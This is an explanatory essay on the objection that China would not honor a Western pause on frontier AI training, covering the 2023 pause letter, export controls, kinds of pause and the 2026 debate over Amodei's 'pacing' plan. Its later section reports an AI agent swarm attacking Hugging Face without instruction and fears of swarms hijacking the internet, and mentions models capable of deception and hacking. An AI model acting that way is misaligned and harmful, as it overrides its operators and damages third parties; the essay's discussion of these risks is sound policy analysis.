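# The objection that China would not honor a Western pause on frontier AI training

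## The 2023 pause letter and what it asked of other countries

Since 2023 a number of researchers and technology executives have asked AI developers to stop, or at least slow, the training of their most capable systems until people know better how to control them. A common objection is that if American and European developers stopped, Chinese developers would carry on and take the lead in a powerful technology. This was among the first replies to an open letter of March 2023, and people raised it again in September 2026, when heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. The strength of the objection depends a good deal on the kind of pause proposed, and the 2023 letter left that partly open.

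### The letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The institute's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter is dated 22 March but came out on 29 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023). OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, its newest language model, about two weeks earlier.

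Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published after the letter on 31 March. Kahn (2023) reported the first signatories in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The total later passed 31,000.

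"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. The pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Existing models could stay in use, and companies could keep refining them. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system meeting them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

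Kahn pointed out on the day of publication that the letter neither defines a model's "power" nor explains how anyone would verify the pause. It also doesn't mention China, the United States or any other country, or specify which "governments" it means. The closest it comes to a checking mechanism is the tracking of "large pools of computational capability", which it lists as a longer-term goal for regulators, not as a way to police the six-month pause. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who opposed the idea, told his Twitter followers that there was no realistic way to carry out a moratorium unless governments stepped in. The letter had already called for governments to impose a moratorium if the pause could not be enacted quickly.

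### Compute, chips and export controls

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models each year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggests defining it either by capability, so that a model counts if its general abilities exceed some threshold, or more simply by the amount of computation used to train the model.

In its FAQ, the institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, but it gave no figure. It wrote that most researchers agree total computation is a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system is.

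Training a language model means running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, over and over so that its predictions improve. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. *Training compute* is the total count of these operations, and the unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation). The arithmetic is easy:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

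Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a developer has ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^14 operations a second. In ninety days they will perform about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. With chips half as fast, the developer would need either twenty thousand of them or 180 days, and would usually have a larger electricity bill. Advanced chips matter so much because they reduce the time, hardware and power needed, though a developer without them can in principle still complete the same computation.

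The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause*, a brief for governments published on 12 April 2023, noted that models such as GPT-4 needed thousands of specialised chips running for months. It also reproduced an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that training GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next closest model and about seventy times as much as OpenAI's own GPT-3. OpenAI had not published the real figure. If the estimate was anywhere near right, very few organisations could have broken the proposed pause.

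Compute also appeals to regulators because it is physical. Methods and data can be emailed abroad and skilled people can change employers, but thousands of chips have to be housed somewhere, and only a few companies can make them. Building on this, the April brief proposed that governments require a full risk assessment before developers get large amounts of compute, monitor how data centres in their jurisdictions use it, and have chip firmware alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. These measures would provide some of the verification that the letter had left out, but each government would monitor the data centres on its own soil, with coordination in an international body to come "eventually".

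The United States already limited access to compute through *export controls*, which are government restrictions on what companies may sell abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting many advanced chips and related components to certain destinations. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the controls cover high-end AI chips and the equipment for manufacturing them, and the Biden administration meant them to undercut Chinese access to leading-edge AI. The institute's brief identified two gaps. Licences applied only to some destinations, so they provided no information about large training runs inside the United States. Companies in the restricted places had also got round the rule by renting compute from cloud providers instead of buying chips.

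Export controls and a pause bind different people, though they are easily confused because both are supposed to keep Chinese developers from racing ahead. Export controls bind the sellers, so they don't need Beijing's consent. Somebody in China would have to agree to a pause for it to cover Chinese developers, because it binds whoever trains the models.

### Three different pauses

The word "pause" does not specify who has to agree to what. During a debate on the subject in September 2023, Davidmanheim (2023) remarked in *What's in a Pause?* that it makes little sense to agree or disagree with a policy that has no details. How one side's stopping depends on the other's is the most important detail for the China objection.

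In a *unilateral pause*, the developers of one country stop regardless of what anybody else does. The plainest form of the objection is aimed at this kind of pause. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-funded think tank, had it in mind when he warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage", in a statement that appears in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*. China would keep training, but strictly speaking it would not be failing to honor the pause, because nobody would have asked it to promise anything.

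A *conditional pause* starts only when others agree to stop as well. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, came close to this position in the week of the letter. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, recounts an interview in which Pichai was asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied, and added that he saw no effective way to do it without governments. Pichai did not promise to stop if his competitors did, but his answer shows how a condition changes the risk. If China refuses to join a conditional pause, the pause never begins, so nobody loses a lead, but it also provides none of the intended safety.

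In a *mutual verified pause*, the United States and China both stop, and each can check on the other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since proposed an agreement of this type, in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. This is the only type of pause that China could "honor" in the ordinary sense, because China would have agreed to it. The worry is that it would secretly break the agreement.

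Someone who says that China would not honor a pause may mean that China would keep training while others paused, refuse to join, or join and cheat. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. A government might well exploit a rival's unilateral halt but keep an agreement that it had signed and that inspectors could check.

As written, the letter asked for something very close to a mutual, verified pause. "All key actors" leaves no room for a national exception, and "verifiable" suggests that others could check compliance. The fallback, a moratorium by "governments", is less specific. It could mean many governments acting together, but if only Washington had adopted it, the pause would have been unilateral.

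In practice, the institute was addressing people who were nearly all in the West. The FAQ describes the call as aimed at "a very small pool of actors", and the developers it names as having acknowledged the risks are OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and DeepMind in London. Besides the English original, the institute's page lists versions in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but none in Chinese. This Western focus may only reflect who was able to train such models that spring. Some Chinese researchers did support the letter. The Future of Life Institute's PDF edition lists Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, among the prominent signatories. Several other specialists in mainland China and Hong Kong voiced support, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.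 But within days, leading Chinese technology firms said that they did not want a pause or a slowdown, according to China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). If those firms were key actors, the letter's condition that the pause include all key actors was already unmet.

The institute addressed the worry about other countries in two sentences of its FAQ. It wrote that nobody among the largest developers "wins" by developing systems that are extremely powerful, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and that six months is not long enough for others to catch up.

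The first argument applies to a pause of any length, but it will persuade only a government that already thinks the next systems might escape control. The second doesn't require that belief. It is a claim about speed, and whether it is true depends on how far behind the followers actually were. It also covers only the shortest pause the letter allowed. The letter asked for *at least* six months, the April brief described a halt lasting until laboratories had adequate safety protocols in place, and the FAQ acknowledged that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Even if the second argument showed that a six-month pause was safe, it gave no reason to accept a two-year one.

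Under a pause that bound everyone, a developer still behind GPT-4 could have trained systems up to GPT-4's level but not beyond it. Developers that paused could be overtaken only if others did not stop. By relying on the pause being short, the institute was therefore defending a weaker proposal than the one in its letter.

Six months after the letter, Tegmark described the international side more fully in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said that each government should first make sure it could restrain its own companies and researchers. The governments should then talk to each other, much as Washington and Moscow once did about avoiding nuclear war. This process could lead to a mutual pause, but it could hardly have been completed in the six months that the letter specified.

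### What followed

No laboratory announced a pause, though OpenAI said in spring 2023 that it was not training a successor to GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports the chief executive's statements from those months. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". In May he told a US Senate hearing that it had no plans to start within six months. But OpenAI could change this timetable whenever it liked, and it was meanwhile building other things on top of GPT-4 that, in his view, raised safety issues the letter had missed.

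His account was also hard to check. In February, the bank Morgan Stanley had inferred from Nvidia's graphics-card sales figures that GPT-5 was already in training. Outsiders had only that inference and the chief executive's word to judge whether one American company was doing a large training run.

Altman did sign a public warning at the end of May, in which the signatories called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was one sentence long (Fortune, 2023) and contained no request for a pause.

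The six months ran out on 22 September 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported progress in the form of a stronger draft AI law in the European Union, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, noted in the same release that no new laws had passed. The institute's subsequent newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, said that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between AI companies had if anything intensified. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause, and had wanted to make it respectable to ask whether development should slow down at all.

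## The case that a pause would hand China the lead

### The objectors of 2023

In April 2023, less than a month after the pause letter came out, a US Senate Armed Services subcommittee questioned three specialists about artificial intelligence. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who opposed a pause, asked whether the United States should expect its competitors to pause too. According to Fox News, all three witnesses spoke against pausing, for different reasons.

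Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, called it "close to impossible" to broker an international pause that could be verified. He also couldn't see how the United States would benefit from one. He did support other restraints, and suggested that the government license new models, clamp down on open models that people might misuse, and tightly restrict exports of AI technology.

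Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence services, worried more about the values built into Chinese systems. Beijing had already said that generative models must display "socialist characteristics" and must not enable the overthrow of the state. Sankar argued that if Chinese AI became the world's standard, those constraints would spread with it, so "ceding our nascent advantage here may not be wise". Josh Lospinoso, head of the cybersecurity company Shift5, expected that "our adversaries would continue development" during a pause and that the United States would give away its leadership on ethics and norms.

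Investors had been saying much the same since the day after the letter. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) listed five kinds of early criticism, only one of which concerned China. Other critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do or ignored the harm it was already doing. Meyer quoted Daniel Petre, a veteran technology investor, on China. If OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all stopped, Petre asked, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Meyer described as reliably pro-Big Tech, wanted the United States to speed up.

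Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a six-month pause because "it will simply benefit China", although he wanted everybody to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. Prakash (2023), in *A top venture capitalist says China’s ability to take risks*, reported his view alongside that of Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI. Khosla, thinking about the next twenty years, said that Americans should not take their lead for granted, because China can "take many more risks, make many more errors", and that democracy and freedom of speech were at stake. His reason would apply whether or not anybody paused, but a pause would make the problem worse.

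The economist Tyler Cowen combined the warning about China with a distrust of government. According to an unfriendly summary in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the letter, Cowen argued that regulation does not work as intended and that temporary government programs often become permanent. The second point matters for the China objection because the Future of Life Institute's assurance that nobody could catch up in six months is no use if the pause lasts six years. Mowshowitz replied that the letter proposed a voluntary pause by laboratories, so there would be no government program to become permanent. He also thought that at most four organisations could train anything beyond GPT-4 within the six months, and that so short a pause would barely reduce OpenAI's lead.

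### The same answer in September 2026

By September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies were also asking for restraint. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him.

Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that a journalist asked President Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails were possible, but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen".

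He was harsher on social media the next day. In a post reproduced by the conservative outlet RedState in *Trump* (2026), he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He also claimed that Washington already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. RedState linked this claim to an episode in June, when the administration blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds.

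In *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, Phifer (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that AI companies could halt their work at any time. On NBC, Johnson said that he favoured some safety measures but that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. In *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, Murphy (2026) quotes him as saying that if the government began to regulate AI development, "China will overlap us". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, disagreed and wanted Congress to act to slow development.

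In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the administration's relations with China on AI, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Days after Amodei's essay, he told a House committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). In October he repeated, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

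Bessent also questioned the companies' motives. At the same hearing, he said they were offering to slow down together in return for a liability waiver, and he urged Congress to refuse. But the waiver Amodei requests in the essay passage quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* covers "certain kinds of safety conversations", which is much narrower than a general exemption for harm a model causes. FedScoop does note that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability.

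The officials' advice to the companies is hard to reconcile with their warnings about China. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) reported that when an interviewer asked Bessent about executives who fear losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down". Johnson had said that the companies could halt whenever they liked. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told Amodei and the other company heads that they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. But if slowing down would let China overtake the United States, it would do so whether Congress ordered the slowdown or the companies chose it. The officials could reply that companies can reverse a voluntary slowdown as soon as a Chinese rival draws close, whereas Congress might take months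 to repeal a law. But anyone who argues this way is objecting to compulsion, and has accepted that some slowing is tolerable.

Trump and Johnson were also talking about a slowdown by Americans alone. But Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, was asking for "mutual slowing" by the United States and China. He thought the two countries would otherwise run the same race against each other, which could be just as dangerous. Trump did not take this up, and in late September, Stan reports, he said he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

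The two governments did set up a dialogue on advanced AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a November speech in which Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing models before release and communicate about serious incidents. The arrangement includes no commitment to slow development. Until Washington proposes a mutual pause, nobody can learn from Beijing's answer whether it would refuse one.

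### Four premises

The speakers above left most of their reasoning unstated. Written out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. Beijing would refuse to join a pause, or would sign and then cheat.
2. Other countries would not notice the cheating in time to respond.
3. Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier to overtake while others stand still.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that the pause reduces.

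An objector does not always have to defend all four premises. Against a unilateral pause, premise 1 is easy to satisfy, since Chinese developers need only carry on as they are. Premise 2 is unnecessary, because China has promised nothing and a Chinese company that trains a better model will probably advertise it. Being able to watch Chinese progress would, if anything, reassure American officials, because they could call off the pause when the gap got small. The objector still has to show that Chinese developers would catch up before the pause ended, and that this would be worse than the danger from AI. Even if the answer to Petre's question about whether the Chinese would stop is obviously no, it doesn't follow that they would take the lead, because that answer establishes only premise 1.

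The objection is rather weak against a conditional pause, because the pause would not start if China refused. An objector can still say that negotiating such a pause is a waste of time.

For a mutual verified pause, by contrast, the argument depends on premise 2. If China signs and cheats, but the United States finds out within a few weeks, American developers can resume training and China has gained only those weeks. That would hardly be a disaster, unless a few weeks is enough to gain a decisive advantage. If the cheating stays hidden for two years, China could be far ahead before the United States reacts. This is why Matheny's remark about verification is a more serious objection to a mutual pause than anything Petre or Khosla said. Trump's observation that the United States is in the lead has no bearing on whether inspectors could find a hidden training run.

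Premise 3 also changes its meaning under a mutual pause. Followers may train up to the agreed ceiling, so more developers will catch up with the leaders as the pause goes on. A country whose developers have already caught up doesn't have to close a gap before cheating can put it ahead. The present gap between American and Chinese developers therefore gives less protection against cheating in the third year of a pause than in the first month.

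A further difficulty with the third premise is that people mean different things by a lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, distinguishes two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or producing the open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) that everybody else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead on the second measure, citing three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a Chinese model. Sacks has likewise said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race argument by Transformer, an online publication on AI policy. American companies could keep using their existing models to compete for users during a pause. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan would hurt them anyway, because it calls for an owner who can withdraw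 a faulty model, and nobody can withdraw a model that strangers have already downloaded. That objection is specific to Amodei's plan, since a pause need not include such a rule.

Bessent has said that Chinese models are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, though he gave no measure of power. He has also said that Chinese developers distil American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, and he called this stealing. A pause looks risky if Chinese developers are as close behind as he says, but his second claim may weaken that objection. If they keep up largely by copying, an American halt would leave them with less to copy, and they might slow down as well.

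Premise 4 compares two dangers, so whether someone accepts it depends on how serious they think each one is. Trump finds it easy to accept because he expects that the feared disasters "won't happen". By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote in a post that RedState reproduced that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. Someone who shares that estimate can still oppose a pause, but has to argue that a Chinese lead would be worse or that a pause would hardly reduce the risk.

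### Why a small chance of cheating can be enough

Many agreements survive some cheating. If one country exceeds its fishing quota, the others protest and the stock shrinks a little, but the agreement usually continues. People who hold the strongest form of the China objection think an AI pause is different because a single successful breach could give the violator a permanent lead.

Washington's phrase for this is *decisive strategic advantage*, the idea that whoever first builds sufficiently capable AI will gain a dominance that nobody else can undo. Transformer reports that the idea became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, together with the beliefs that such AI was near and would arrive suddenly. AI systems that do AI research might create such an advantage. If each generation speeds up the building of the next, a lead of a few months will widen, and the leader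 could turn it into military or economic power before others catch up.

Some arithmetic shows how this affects the case for a mutual pause:

expected loss from cheating = chance that China cheats × chance that nobody notices in time × chance that the cheater gets ahead × harm of a Chinese lead

Suppose, with invented figures, that the three chances are 30%, 30% and 50%. Multiplying them gives a 4.5% chance of a Chinese breakaway. Most people would accept that risk for a real gain in safety if the harm were some lost export markets, but they might find it intolerable if the harm were permanent subjection to a hostile government. So someone who believes the harm would be enormous can object to a pause without believing that China would probably cheat.

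High stakes also raise the first of those chances, because a government that expects the winner to take everything has a stronger motive to break its word. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei himself accepts this about a broad agreement to limit the rate of AI development. He thinks the incentive to defect could be enormous, and that any agreement would need either strong verification or terms so limited that a breach would not give the cheater an existential military advantage.

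But supporters of a pause can use the same arithmetic, because they are also multiplying a modest probability by an enormous harm. Suppose that a pause would lower the chance of losing control of AI by five percentage points, and that losing control would be just as bad as a Chinese lead. On the invented figures, the pause is then narrowly worth it, because five is more than 4.5. If losing control would be twice as bad, a reduction of 2.3 points would be enough. A small chance of a terrible outcome cannot settle the question when both sides can point to one. The objector has to compare the two risks, and premise 4 is meant to make that comparison.

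The 4.5% also overstates how much risk a pause adds if China might take a decisive lead anyway. Khosla thought America could lose its lead even without a pause. If the chance of a decisive Chinese lead was 3% without a pause, pausing would add only 1.5 percentage points.

The argument that even a small chance of Chinese cheating rules out a pause works only for people who believe that the AI race has a finish and that the result is permanent. The witnesses at the 2023 hearing talked mostly about standards, norms and ethics. A country can lose influence over these gradually and win some of it back, so a slight chance of cheating would be a poor reason to turn down an agreement that made AI much safer. Trump was plainly talking about a permanent result when he said "whoever wins AI wins", but in his reported remarks he did not explain why winning would be final.

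### Who gains from the race story

Some critics think the idea of a race with China has influence in Washington because of the people who profit from it. Transformer makes this case at length and dates the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

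Companies also used the argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if the United States restricted innovations such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one for weaker copyright limits on training data.

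Defence companies used the argument about China to sell their products. Palantir and Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, argued that China was a threat and pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The Defense Department's request for AI spending meanwhile rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

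Several of those who objected in 2023 are part of this history. Sankar was an executive of Palantir, and Khosla had invested in OpenAI. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Matheny had served on it. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending. Matheny's interest is harder to identify because RAND does not sell AI, though it did receive money from Open Philanthropy. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder.

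None of this shows that the four premises are false. Vaccine makers profit when people fear an epidemic, but the epidemic may still be real. Transformer acknowledges that some people who tell the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also argues that the story misdescribes China, because China's plans put more weight on spreading AI through the economy than on reaching general intelligence first. If that is right, it weakens the objection whether or not anyone has made money from the race.

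Motives matter when an argument rests on somebody's word. Altman's listeners had to take his word for his claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project while he was asking them for billions. Some premises can be checked independently. Outsiders can test Chinese models and compare them with American ones, and engineers can study whether a large data centre could stay hidden. Judgements about what Beijing intends depend more on trust, so it is fair to ask what the person making them stands to gain.

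Supporters of a pause have been suspected of commercial motives too. Khosla said he "80% suspect[s]" Musk of backing the 2023 pause so that his own companies could catch up. Bessent has accused the large laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. Some of those who asked for a slowdown in 2026 had also helped spread the story of a race with China. Amodei had argued for export controls by warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. If commercial interest fully explained their positions, he and Altman would presumably have kept saying that America had no time to slow down.

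Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research that the Transformer article draws on, worries instead that the story could become self-fulfilling. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai. Its first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, attended the conference and recalls a Chinese participant saying that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If the participant was right, American officials who expect Beijing to refuse a pause may be making a refusal more likely.

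## The replies: slow down within the lead, or stop together

People who want AI development to slow have given two main answers to the China objection. Some say the United States can slow down by itself, as long as it slows by less than its lead, which requires no trust in Beijing. Others say that hardly anyone proposes the unilateral pause that the objectors attack, and that the real proposal is for both countries to stop. For that to work, Beijing would have to sign an agreement and keep it, or at least fear that inspectors would catch it cheating.

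### Spending part of the lead

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates how much safety rules would slow the United States in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. By his estimate, the United States has about ten times China's total computing power, which he takes to be worth one to two years of progress. He then estimates the cost of complying with the best-known American safety bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government if they could.

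METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run tests of this kind, spend $5 million and $15 million a year by Alexander's estimate, and he allows $25 million for a large company to do the same. He guessed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add a thousandth at most. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the true figure nearer 1%. He adds another 1% for what he expects campaigners to ask for next, which is outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. A developer with a fixed budget whose costs rise by 2% can afford about 2% less compute:

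10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

So a country that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best can still train one about 9.8 times bigger.

Alexander also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and there will be ten such rules. If each rule added 10% and the costs compounded, training would cost 2.6 times as much and the advantage would fall below four to one. That would be a serious loss, but by his account selling China advanced chips would be worse. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips directly.

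This is a good defence of regulation, because a safety test adds a small percentage to the price of a training run. It doesn't work for a halt, because a developer that stops training gets no new models, however many chips it owns. During a halt, the leader's only protection is the time the follower needs to catch up, and each year of halting uses up a year of it. Alexander doesn't claim otherwise. When he turns to people who want to stop AI progress entirely, he drops the arithmetic and points out that most of them want a mutual pause.

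Many proposals fall somewhere between a 2% surcharge and a halt. Suppose that Chinese developers keep improving at a steady rate, and that American developers, who had been improving at the same rate, drop to some fraction of it. Then:

months until China draws level = American lead in months ÷ (1 − American speed as a fraction of Chinese speed)

| American lead | At three-quarter speed | At half speed | With a full halt |
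|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 48 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 96 months | 48 months | 24 months |

The Americans can use up their lead quickly or slowly, but either way, by the time China catches up, they will have delayed their own progress by exactly the length of that lead. This assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on copying American models. If they do, the Americans can delay by more than the lead before China catches up.

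### Amodei's plan

The chief executive of Anthropic based his plan of September 2026 on this idea of a budget. He called it "pacing the frontier", which was also the title of an open letter that his essay links to. The writer Jasmine Sun, discussing the week's events on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, dated the letter to the end of July and said the debate had been escalating since. In the same discussion, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

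In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have answered the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking. He thinks studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models worth studying because they misbehave in informative ways.

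Two developments persuaded him that the extra time was now necessary. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

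His plan does not halt training. Companies would take long enough over each model to align and safeguard it, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
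2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

One reply is that the democracies can slow down before China joins, but only within their lead. Amodei writes that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, in passages that Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If the companies slow down by more than that, Amodei expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. He thinks those projects would take the alignment risks that American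 companies were trying to avoid, and that if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in November he wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One extra year would use up even a twelve-month lead, and two would exceed it, so the laboratories would need a bigger lead to take that time without falling behind.

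He would therefore refuse to sell China advanced chips or the equipment for making them, crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and tighten security at American AI companies. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". But the swarm he fears could arrive within a year, so any slowdown before then would have to use up some of the existing lead.

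In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. That is between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months, but since only one company delayed, the national lead hardly changed. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length, and China imposed nothing similar, the lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. The true delay would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

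According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's short answer to worries about China is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. To restrain China, Amodei backs three bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He would also limit China's remote use of data centres, since renting chips in Southeast Asia is a way round the export controls.

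He describes four levels of ambition for coordination with Beijing, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* sets out in part. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The highest is a full pause. He seems confident only about the lowest. In a television interview that Shultz describes, he granted only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty on biological weapons. By November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

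In the New Indian Express article, the policy analyst Aditya Sinha doubts that the SALT comparison works. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training an AI model's successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Amodei admits that companies might game limits on the inputs to training.

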